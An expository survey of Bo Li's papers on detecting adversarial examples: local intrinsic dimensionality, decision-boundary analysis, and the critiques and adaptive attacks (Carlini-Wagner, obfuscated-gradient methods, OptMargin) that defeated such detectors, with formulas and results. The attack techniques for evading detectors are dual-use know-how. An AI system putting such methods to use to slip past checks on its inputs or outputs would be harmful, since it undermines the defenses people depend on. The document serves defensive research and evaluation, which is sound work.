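# Bo Li's work on characterizing and detecting adversarial examples

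## What a detector of adversarial examples does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers demonstrated the effect on neural networks in 2013 and 2014, first with images, and it has since been found in models for speech, text and much else. Models that give the right answer despite the change proved hard to build, and by 2017 a number of researchers had turned to building detectors, which seemed a more modest goal. A detector accepts or rejects an input according to whether it looks adversarial.

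A detector relies on a measurable difference between adversarial examples and ordinary inputs. The computer scientist Bo Li co-authored three papers that each proposed such a difference, all published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), written with Xingjun Ma, the first author, and seven others, measures how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from an input. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018), with Warren He and Dawn Song, examines the surfaces near an input where the model's predicted class changes. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2019), with Zhuolin Yang, Pin-Yu Chen and Song, checks whether the transcript of part of a recording agrees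 with the transcript of the whole. Li was at the University of California, Berkeley, and then moved to the University of Illinois.

### Two ways to make an adversarial example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker raises or lowers each number in a photograph of a truck by at most 8, a person still sees the same truck, perhaps a little grainier, but an ordinary classifier may label it an airplane.

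The size of the change is called the distortion, and it depends on which distance one uses. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. Here it is 8, which researchers write as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every one of the 3,072 numbers changes by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74.

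The fast gradient attack, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes a single step. The attacker starts from the model's loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model does worse on input x with true label y. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it would make matters worse or better for the model. The attacker then moves every number by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

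x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes many steps and searches for the smallest change that causes the error. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used a version that steers the image towards a chosen wrong class t by minimizing

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( best rival score − score of t, −κ ).

The scores are the model's raw outputs for each class, before it converts them into probabilities. The squared distance keeps the distortion small. The term ℓ falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ, the confidence of the attack. At κ = 0 the image is only just classified as t, and a larger κ widens the lead but requires more distortion. The constant c balances the two aims. The attacker uses binary search to find a value large enough to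 change the image's class but not so large that it distorts the image more than necessary.

How well a defense does in testing depends a good deal on the confidence of the adversarial examples, meaning how strongly the classifier favors the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested a simple defense that blurs the image by averaging over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels. Blurring undid 80% of the low-confidence examples, but an attacker could still defeat the defense by raising the confidence and accepting three times the distortion.

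### Scores, thresholds and what AUC leaves out

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more adversarial examples but also more ordinary inputs. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Many papers summarize this trade-off with one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

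Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. A detector that scores 80% of adversarial examples above every ordinary input, but cannot tell the rest from ordinary inputs, has an AUC of 0.9. So does a detector that scores 80% of ordinary inputs below every adversarial example, but cannot tell the remaining ordinary inputs from adversarial examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches 5%. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives.

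A more serious limitation is that an AUC applies only to the batch of adversarial examples on which it was measured. In an oblivious attack, the attacker fools the model without regard to the detector, so a high AUC means that the detector gives high scores to the typical output of one attack program. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and can add its score to the quantity that the attack minimizes. For each image, this attacker needs only one nearby point that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts. An average over examples from an oblivious attack is little evidence of whether such a point exists anywhere in the image's neighbourhood.

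### The re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven recent papers and considered three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know a detector was in place. The second knew everything, including the detector's parameters. The third knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but had to develop attacks on a copy trained on different data. Six of the ten did much worse than their authors had believed, even against the first attacker. Against the second, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

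Detection rates depended heavily on the attack. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had trained a small network to detect adversarial examples from the classifier's inner layers, and it caught 99% of those produced by the fast gradient attack and another simple method. In the oblivious case, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. The adaptive attack defeated the detector completely, with distortions too small to see.

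Some supposed signs of adversarial examples turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial images vary more than ordinary ones along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. This was true on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because its border pixels are almost always exactly zero and an attack changes them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. A method by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, which estimates how typical an image is of its predicted class, did even worse on CIFAR-10, where it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

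The detector that held up best was also by Feinman's group. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects inputs on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and would have seemed fairly good had they stopped there. They traced the failure to their attack's objective, which changed too unevenly to optimize well. They rewrote it as an average over several fixed versions of the randomized network and then succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion on CIFAR-10 had to grow about fivefold but remained imperceptible.

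In a paper published in November 2017, Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found an inherent property of adversarial examples that distinguishes them from ordinary images. Li's papers, the first two of which appeared at ICLR the following spring, proposed such properties, so they had to address this conclusion.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues (2020), the share of defenses with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The four researchers circumvented all thirteen defenses they picked from leading conferences, including the speech detector Li had co-authored, without needing new techniques. Almost all thirteen had come with an adaptive test, but the original authors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, or had optimized a quantity that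 did not track whether the attack succeeded.

Even a small mistake in an adaptive attack can make a defense look stronger than it is, and the people who design the test usually want the defense to survive. Xuwang Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class, and an input had to satisfy only the detector for the class the model predicted. Their own adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, which wasted most of the permitted distortion. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

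### Tramèr's reduction from classification to detection

Detection looked easier than correct classification because a detector can reject an altered input, while a classifier has to recover the right label. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the option to reject at most doubles the distance an input can be altered before the defense fails, if one ignores computing time.

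The proof uses a precise definition of robustness for a model f that returns either a label or a rejection. The model is robust on an image x with true label y, at distance ε, if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either returns y or rejects. Without the condition on the unaltered image, a model that rejects everything would count as robust.

From f one can build a classifier g that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input z, it works as follows:

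1. Run f on z. If f accepts, return its label.
2. If f rejects, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives it. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose f is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x to some z at most ε/2 away. The unaltered x lies in the region that g searches, and f accepts it, so the search finds at least one accepted point. Let x′ be the accepted point g uses. It lies within ε/2 of z, and z lies within ε/2 of x, so by the triangle inequality x′ lies within ε of x. At that distance f either rejects or returns the correct label y. Since f accepts x′, it labels x′ as y, and g returns y. This holds for every image on which f is robust, so the accuracy of g under attack at ε/2 is at least that of f at ε.

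Suppose a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. An attacker changes the truck image by up to 4/255, and the detector rejects the result. The slow classifier then searches all images within 4/255 of the altered one. These include the original, which the detector accepts as a truck. Any other accepted image in that region is at most 8/255 from the original, so it must also be labeled "truck". The detector therefore yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance.

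Nobody could run this classifier, since the search in 3,072 dimensions is intractable. Tramèr argues that it probably still counts against the detector, because g needs no more training data than f, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they trained on, but they do poorly on new ones. He grants that nobody knows whether unlimited computation when classifying an image could help.

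Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2, though the detector's accuracy on unaltered images may drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit this pattern closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered kept 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% at 8/255.

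He then examined 14 published detectors and asked what robust classifier each one's results implied. For papers that gave error rates, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. This calculation isn't possible for papers that reported only an AUC. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more accurate than the best one known. Li's detector based on local dimension was among the 12. Its published results implied at least 99% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 distance of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%. Most of the researchers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

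The check can cast doubt on a detector, but passing it does not show that the detector works. A detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues was one of the two that implied nothing remarkable, yet it was among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented.

### The comparison in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved slowly since then. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% at 8/255. The most robust model that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on unaltered images. The 75.28% may be too high, because on the related data set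 CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the same method at 44.78% under the standard set of attacks but 42.25% under a set tailored to it. In November 2026, *DIGN* (2026) reported 76.11% on CIFAR-10 for a defense that relies on noise, but such defenses are notoriously hard to evaluate.

A classifier does at least as well when the attacker is limited to smaller changes, so the leaderboard's best model must score between 75.28% and 93.6% at 4/255. The 90% in the worked example may therefore be closer to achievable than it was in 2021. Stronger results remain implausible. A detector that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018 implied that a classifier could score at least 81% at 10/255, but the best model of 2026 scores less than that even at 8/255, which is easier.

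New detectors are still tested with adaptive attacks designed by their own developers, because the standard automated attacks do not run directly on many of them. In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare the final model's output with that of copies saved during training. They report detecting more than 97% of adversarial examples in most cases, across 12 attacks, at a false positive rate of 1%. Their adaptive test adds a penalty to the fast gradient attack, a one-step method that Carlini and Wagner had called insufficient on its own. At the test's strictest setting, the attack fooled the model in 3.3% of attempts.

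On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gao and colleagues detected 97.45% of the examples from a many-step attack, with 1% false positives. Their classifier was a ResNet-18, a common network that ordinarily mislabels about 7% of unaltered images. If theirs did the same, Tramèr's subtraction implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 89% at 4/255, ten points above the 2021 record, even though the ResNet-18 had no special training against attacks.

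## Measuring the local dimension of the data around an input

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how fast the number of an input's neighbours grows with distance. Earlier detectors had mostly measured how close or how dense those neighbours are. To show the difference, Ma and colleagues drew an ordinary point and an adversarial one, each with 50 neighbours at the same average distance and with the same estimated density. The estimated dimension is 1.53 around the ordinary point and 4.36 around the adversarial one.

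### From volume growth to an estimate

If the radius of a disc doubles, its area grows fourfold, and if the radius of a ball doubles, its volume grows eightfold. In m dimensions volume grows as r^m, so the dimension follows from any two radii and their volumes:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

For the ball this gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

With data, probability takes the place of volume. Let F(r) be the chance that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of an input x, and F′(r) the rate at which that chance grows with r. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x is

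LID = r · F′(r) / F(r), as r tends to 0.

When F(r) is proportional to r^m, the formula gives exactly m. Real data are less regular, so the LID is rarely a whole number. It roughly indicates the dimension of the surface that best fits the data near x.

Nobody knows F for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances r₁, r₂, … r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours in a sample:

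LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]^−1

The estimator assumes that F follows a power law close to x. The chance that a neighbour's distance from x is at most a fraction t of r_k is then t^m, so the negative logarithm of the neighbour's distance divided by r_k has mean 1/m. The estimate of m is the reciprocal of the average of these negative logarithms over the neighbours.

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios of each distance to the largest are −0.69, −0.34, −0.14 and 0. These average −0.29, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 3.4. For neighbours at 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 1.0, the average is −0.075 and the estimate is about 13.4. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are at almost the same distance, as they are in a high-dimensional ball, where nearly all the volume lies close to the outer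 edge.

Both estimates are too high because four neighbours are too few for accuracy. The distances in the example are those of points spread evenly through two and eight dimensions, so the true values are two and eight. With 20 neighbours, the same calculation gives estimates about 14% too high. A detector can work despite this error because it only has to give adversarial and ordinary inputs different scores.

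### Why an adversarial example might score higher

Real photographs of trucks vary in angle, lighting, colour and other ways, but in far fewer than 3,072. Many researchers therefore picture the data as lying on or near surfaces of low dimension. An attack can change all 3,072 numbers independently, so it very probably moves the image off its surface. Ma and colleagues expect the space of adversarial examples around the new point to have a much higher dimension than the surface. They also expect the altered image to have neighbours from several surfaces, because an image surrounded almost entirely by trucks would probably still be classified as a truck. Together, these neighbours span more dimensions than neighbours from a single surface.

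Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation, and it falls short of a proof. The definition of LID lets r shrink to zero, but if ordinary data lie only on the surface, there are none very close to a point off it. F(r) is then zero and the ratio has no value. The estimator works at a finite distance, where the effect depends on how far the attack has moved the image compared with how far away its neighbours are. Suppose the surface is flat, has m dimensions and is evenly filled, and the altered image lies a distance h from it. The data within r of the image then fill a disc of radius √(r² − h²), and

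r · F′(r) / F(r) = m · r² / (r² − h²).

This is greater than m, but only slightly when r is much larger than h. In the experiments, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.37, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by more than 10. In this simple model, the dimension would rise by about 0.1%, far too little to detect.

The geometry of the pixels therefore cannot explain much of the high dimension, which seems to arise largely from what the network does with the image. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The LID became useful only in the network's late, fully connected layers, and it worked best at the softmax layer, the final layer, which outputs a probability for each class.

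### The detector and its results

Ma and colleagues compute the LID from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained a classifier on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They discarded the test images that the classifier got wrong and used 80% of the rest to train the detector, which takes four steps:

1. Divide the ordinary images into minibatches of 100.
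2. Make an adversarial version of each image, and a noisy version with a random change of the same size.
3. At every layer, estimate the LID of all 300 images from their nearest neighbours among the 100 ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for SVHN.
4. Train a logistic regression, which weights and adds the LID values from all the layers to produce one score. Adversarial images form one class, and ordinary and noisy images together form the other.

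The noisy images are included because a detector should not reject an input for harmless noise. The detector reduces each image to one number per layer, which makes 26 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network, counting every operation as a separate layer. It judges a new image by comparing it with a minibatch of ordinary training images.

Ma and colleagues compared LID with the two methods of Feinman's group, kernel density (how typical an image is) and Bayesian uncertainty (how much a randomized network's answers vary). They used the fast gradient attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack and three others. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient step in small increments, and they ran one version that stops at the first error and one that always takes 50 steps. The saliency map attack changes the two most effective pixels at a time. The results on CIFAR-10, as AUC in percent, were:

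| Attack | Density and uncertainty combined | LID | LID, trained only on the fast gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 70.40 | 82.38 | 82.38 |
| Iterative, stops at first error | 81.33 | 82.51 | 82.30 |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 98.90 | 99.78 | 91.61 |
| Saliency map | 88.91 | 95.87 | 89.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.77 | 98.94 | 93.32 |

LID had the highest AUC for every attack on all three datasets. Its AUC was lowest against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, but about 97% against the same attack on MNIST and SVHN.

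In the middle column, the detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on. The last column is a harder test because it uses attacks the detector was not trained on, and the detector still did fairly well. Ma and colleagues suggest that different attacks lead to regions of similar dimension. Bayesian uncertainty did very badly in one case. After training on the fast gradient attack, it had an AUC of 2.65% on the 50-step attack, so it almost always ranked the adversarial image as the more ordinary one. Fifty steps probably move an image so far past the decision boundary that the network gives the wrong answer with more confidence than it usually gives a right one.

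Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They added a penalty for high LID, computed at the layer just before the softmax, to the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective and ran the modified attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. It failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images against a detector that used only that layer, and on every image against the full detector. They concluded that an attacker gains nothing by taking LID into account, whereas the same strategy had worked well against kernel density.

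### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) critiqued the paper in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which was out before ICLR 2018 took place. They examined nine papers accepted at the conference that argued for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which means the defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

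Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which changes only in jumps. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier unchanged but computed its gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding. This cut the accuracy of the best version from 80% to 30% at a distortion of 0.031, about 8/255. Other defenses change the image at random, so a gradient computed for one draw misleads the attacker on the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this, and it cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero for a defense that randomly resizes images. A few defenses run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, but an attacker can approximate the chain or search over different variables.

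The researchers also listed signs that a defense merely hides the gradient. A one-step attack may work better than a many-step attack, or random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since such an attack could replace the truck with an airplane.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive test had shown this last sign, since the Carlini-Wagner attack failed almost every time despite having no limit on distortion. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the nearest neighbours. The gradient gives a direction that lowers the LID relative to an image's current neighbours, but as the image moves, its neighbours change and that direction no longer lowers the LID. The attack got stuck, so its failure was weak evidence that no undetected adversarial examples existed.

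Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without an adaptive attack. They targeted only the CIFAR-10 classifier, looking for images it would misclassify with high confidence, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.015, about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. Ma and colleagues had provided a detector trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Athalye and colleagues had trained another on the fast gradient attack.

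Their summary table instead gives an accuracy of 5% at a distortion of 0.031. The defense fails at either accuracy, but the two results do not fit together well, because an attacker who may change the image more should do at least as much damage. If the 5% includes the 3% of adversarial images that the detector rejected, it roughly matches the earlier 2%, but the difference in distortion remains.

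The softmax layer's outputs may explain why confidence matters so much. At κ = 0 the attack stops when the wrong class is barely ahead, so the network may give the altered truck a probability of about 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "airplane". Most ordinary images get nearly all their probability from one class. The altered image is therefore about 0.7 away from every confidently classified truck or airplane, and neighbours at nearly equal distances produce a very high LID. If the attacker continues until "airplane" gets nearly all the probability, the image lands among the ordinary airplanes and its LID no longer stands out. This is probably only a partial explanation, since the 50-step attack also goes well past the boundary, and a detector trained on it reached 99.78%.

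### Confidence and transferred examples

The detector might have failed only because it had never trained on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, using Ma and colleagues' networks and 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pin-Yu Chen later worked with Li on the speech detector.

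They trained a separate detector for each confidence level κ and tested it on the same attack at the same level, which favours the defender. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0, with an AUC of 99%, but only 43% at κ = 20, with an AUC of 83%. One of the two versions of the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, evaded the detector more than half the time even at κ = 0.

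A detector trained on five confidence levels at once did even worse. It caught only 45% of the κ = 0 Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, half as many as the specialized detector caught, and less than 45% in every other test. Lu and colleagues found this surprising. Logistic regression may be too limited for the task because it gives each layer one fixed weight, so it cannot flag high values for one kind of attack and low values for another.

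On MNIST, their detector had an AUC of 89% against the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 99%. Larger changes to the images may have made Ma and colleagues' test easier. Their adversarial examples had an average L2 distortion of 4.21, while Athalye and colleagues needed only 1.45 to fool an undefended MNIST classifier of their own.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and used them against another, a common tactic when the attacker has no access to the target. The detector, which had trained on examples made on the target, caught few of them. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence against the detector. It caught just 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0, but the target classified 96% of them correctly, so there was little reason to reject them. The MNIST results are more damaging because, at κ = 40, the target classified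 only 2% of the elastic-net examples correctly and the detector caught 31%. About two thirds of the images both passed the detector and fooled the target.

### Characterization or defense

Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended LID as a defense, only as a way to explore the properties of adversarial examples. The LID paper's title and stated aim support this. But Ma and colleagues also described the detector as "robust to the Optimization-based attack" in their list of contributions, and ran an adaptive test to support that claim. The claim was wrong, and readers could reasonably take it as one about security.

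The reply also does not fully support the characterization. If LID described adversarial examples in general, it should also distinguish high-confidence ones, which fool the classifier more thoroughly. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a fundamental feature of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and the evidence suggests it is a by-product. The results still support a narrower finding that several standard attacks, at their usual settings, leave a trace in a network's late layers that LID measures better than density does.

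### What became of LID

The theory mainly concerned whether inputs in high-dimensional surroundings are easier to attack. In 2017 Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues, including three of the LID paper's authors, showed that the change needed to alter the expected ranking of a point's nearest neighbours shrinks towards zero as the LID and the amount of data grow. This result applies directly to classifiers that copy the nearest neighbour's label, but only indirectly to neural networks. It also concerns the input before the attack, so it does not show that the attack raises the dimension. As late as 2021, Weerasinghe observed in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* that most research had used LID as a practical defense.

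LID became a standard baseline for detecting adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a second classifier on transformed images and looked for disagreement between it and the original classifier. They reported better detection than with LID, especially when the adversarial changes were small.

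Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, kept the idea but dropped the averaging, because averaging loses information. For example, neighbours at distances 0.31, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 give an LID of about 3.4, and so do neighbours at 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.0, even though the distances are spread very differently. Their method, multiLID, keeps the logarithm for each neighbour as a separate number. It also replaces logistic regression with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can pick up more complicated patterns. It separated ordinary from adversarial images perfectly or almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, on the related CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

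Those results cover six standard attacks, none designed with knowledge of the detector, and Tramèr's subtraction gives a reason to doubt that they extend to all attacks. Lorenz and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 96% of unaltered images. If the detector made no mistakes against any attack at 8/255, that would imply a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 4/255. The most robust model on the 2026 leaderboard is right on only 93.6% of images even without an attack.

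Researchers have since applied LID to problems where nobody is trying to evade it. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) lists detecting AI-generated text among these uses, and proposes estimating LID with diffusion models, which underlie many image generators. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) applied it to wrong answers from language models. They expected false answers to have a higher dimension than true ones, because a false answer would mix the patterns of human text in the question with patterns the model invented.

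They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For every answer, they took the activations at the last word or word fragment, in one of the middle layers, and estimated the LID from 500 neighbours. True answers tended to have a lower LID. For the smaller model, without worked examples in the prompt, the average AUC was 0.737 with the basic estimator that Ma and colleagues had used, and 0.746 with a correction for uneven data. The best competing method, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.694. Even with the correction, the LID method still ranks a false answer as more truthful than a true one about a quarter of the time.

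Yin and colleagues found that the local dimension rises over the first layers and then falls, and that detection works best a layer or two after the peak. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested, on two model architectures and five datasets, several other rules for choosing a layer, and none worked well. The paper then proposed a rule based on the first effective peak in intrinsic dimension, which consistently found the best layer or one close to it. *Less is More* (2025) tracks the local dimensions of a language model's internal representations during training and fine-tuning, as a guide to how well the model will generalize.

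## Examining the decision boundaries around an input

LID compares an input with other images. Another approach is to run the classifier on altered copies of the input and see where its prediction changes. He, Li and Song (2018) used this approach in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, first to defeat an existing defense and then to build a detector.

### Voting over nearby points

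The defense was region classification, which Cao and Gong (2017) had proposed a few months earlier. It classifies random points from a small hypercube centred on the input and returns the most common label. A hypercube of radius r contains every image whose pixel values all lie within r of the input's.

The idea came from a measurement by Cao and Gong. They took a handwritten 0 from MNIST and used three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack to make a classifier label it as each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 random points around each altered image, with r = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the altered images, the classifier correctly labelled the majority of these points 0.

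A Carlini-Wagner example at κ = 0 lies just past the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat there, about half of the random points would fall on each side. A clear majority vote for the right class suggests that the boundary curves tightly around the altered image, so that the wrong class fills only a narrow region.

To choose r, Cao and Gong raised it in small steps and kept the largest value at which the vote was still as accurate on ordinary images as the plain classifier. They needed no adversarial examples to do this, and they settled on 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at a chosen class always fooled the plain classifier, but they fooled the vote less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

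A majority vote has no useful gradient, so Cao and Gong assumed that an attacker would have to fool the plain classifier and hope that the same example also fooled the vote. Their own adaptive attack took an adversarial example and pushed it further in the same direction. It succeeded 64% of the time on MNIST when it doubled the change. On CIFAR-10, the best version multiplied the change by 2.8 and succeeded 85% of the time.

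### OptMargin

He and colleagues found a much cheaper attack, which they named OptMargin. It replaces the random vote with 20 fixed points and searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong at all of them:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′) ], where ℓᵢ(x′) = max( score of y at x′ + vᵢ − best rival score there, −κ )

Here y is the true label and κ is 0, so each term is positive when the model classifies that point correctly and zero when it doesn't. One of the 20 points is x′, and the other 19 are all the same distance from it, in random directions at right angles to one another. Because the points stay fixed during the search, the objective is smooth enough to optimize. Carlini and Wagner had used the same tactic against the randomized detector by Feinman's group.

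CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so 19 directions are a tiny sample, and the direction from the image to a random point in the hypercube will be almost at right angles to all of them. The attack works anyway, probably because moving an image away from the boundary in 19 random directions also moves it away in most others.

Warren He and colleagues measured distortion as a root mean square, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1 for MNIST and from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. The accuracies are for region classification with 100 random points, on 100 test images from each dataset.

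| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Fast gradient | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

On MNIST, OptMargin needed about twice the distortion of the ordinary attack, enough for a person to see the change but still read the digit. On CIFAR-10, it needed 37% more. The obvious alternative, the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40, needed a distortion of 0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10. Students in a 2019 machine learning course at the University of Virginia reran OptMargin and got a similar result, with region classification labeling 4% of the MNIST examples correctly.

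Adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples) did little to help the vote. With it, the vote was 10% accurate against OptMargin on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The vote also did little against the fast gradient attack, on which the plain classifiers scored 9% on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10. It corrected few adversarial examples other than those that stop right at the boundary.

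### Distances, neighbouring classes and purity

OptMargin examples evade a vote over a small region, but examining a larger region might still reveal them. To find out, He and colleagues started at an input and moved in a straight line in a random direction until the classifier's prediction changed. They recorded the distance and the class beyond the boundary, then repeated this in other random directions. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 directions and checked the prediction every 2 units of distortion. On MNIST they used 784 directions, both forwards and backwards, and checked every 0.02 units.

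They used these classes to compute the purity of an input's surroundings. The purity of the top k classes is the largest share of directions that any k classes account for together. Suppose a classifier misclassifies an altered image of a truck as an airplane, and 700 of 1,000 directions from that image lead to "truck", 150 to "ship" and 100 to "bird". The purity is then 0.70 for one class, 0.85 for two and 0.95 for three.

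Ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples were easy to distinguish from ordinary images. The boundary was very close in most directions, and the class beyond it was usually the original one, which confirms that these examples sit in a narrow pocket. OptMargin examples were farther from the boundary, though still closer than ordinary images, and were much harder to distinguish from ordinary images by purity. On MNIST, no threshold on the smallest or median distance separated OptMargin examples from ordinary images well.

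He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on all of the distances. They sorted the distances from shortest to longest, since the directions are random and their order means nothing. Two convolutional layers, which look for patterns among neighbouring entries in the list, process the sorted distances. Two further layers combine the result with the purity of the top one, two and three classes and decide whether the input is adversarial. The errors were:

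| Classifier | Detector trained on | Ordinary images rejected | Carlini-Wagner examples missed | OptMargin examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
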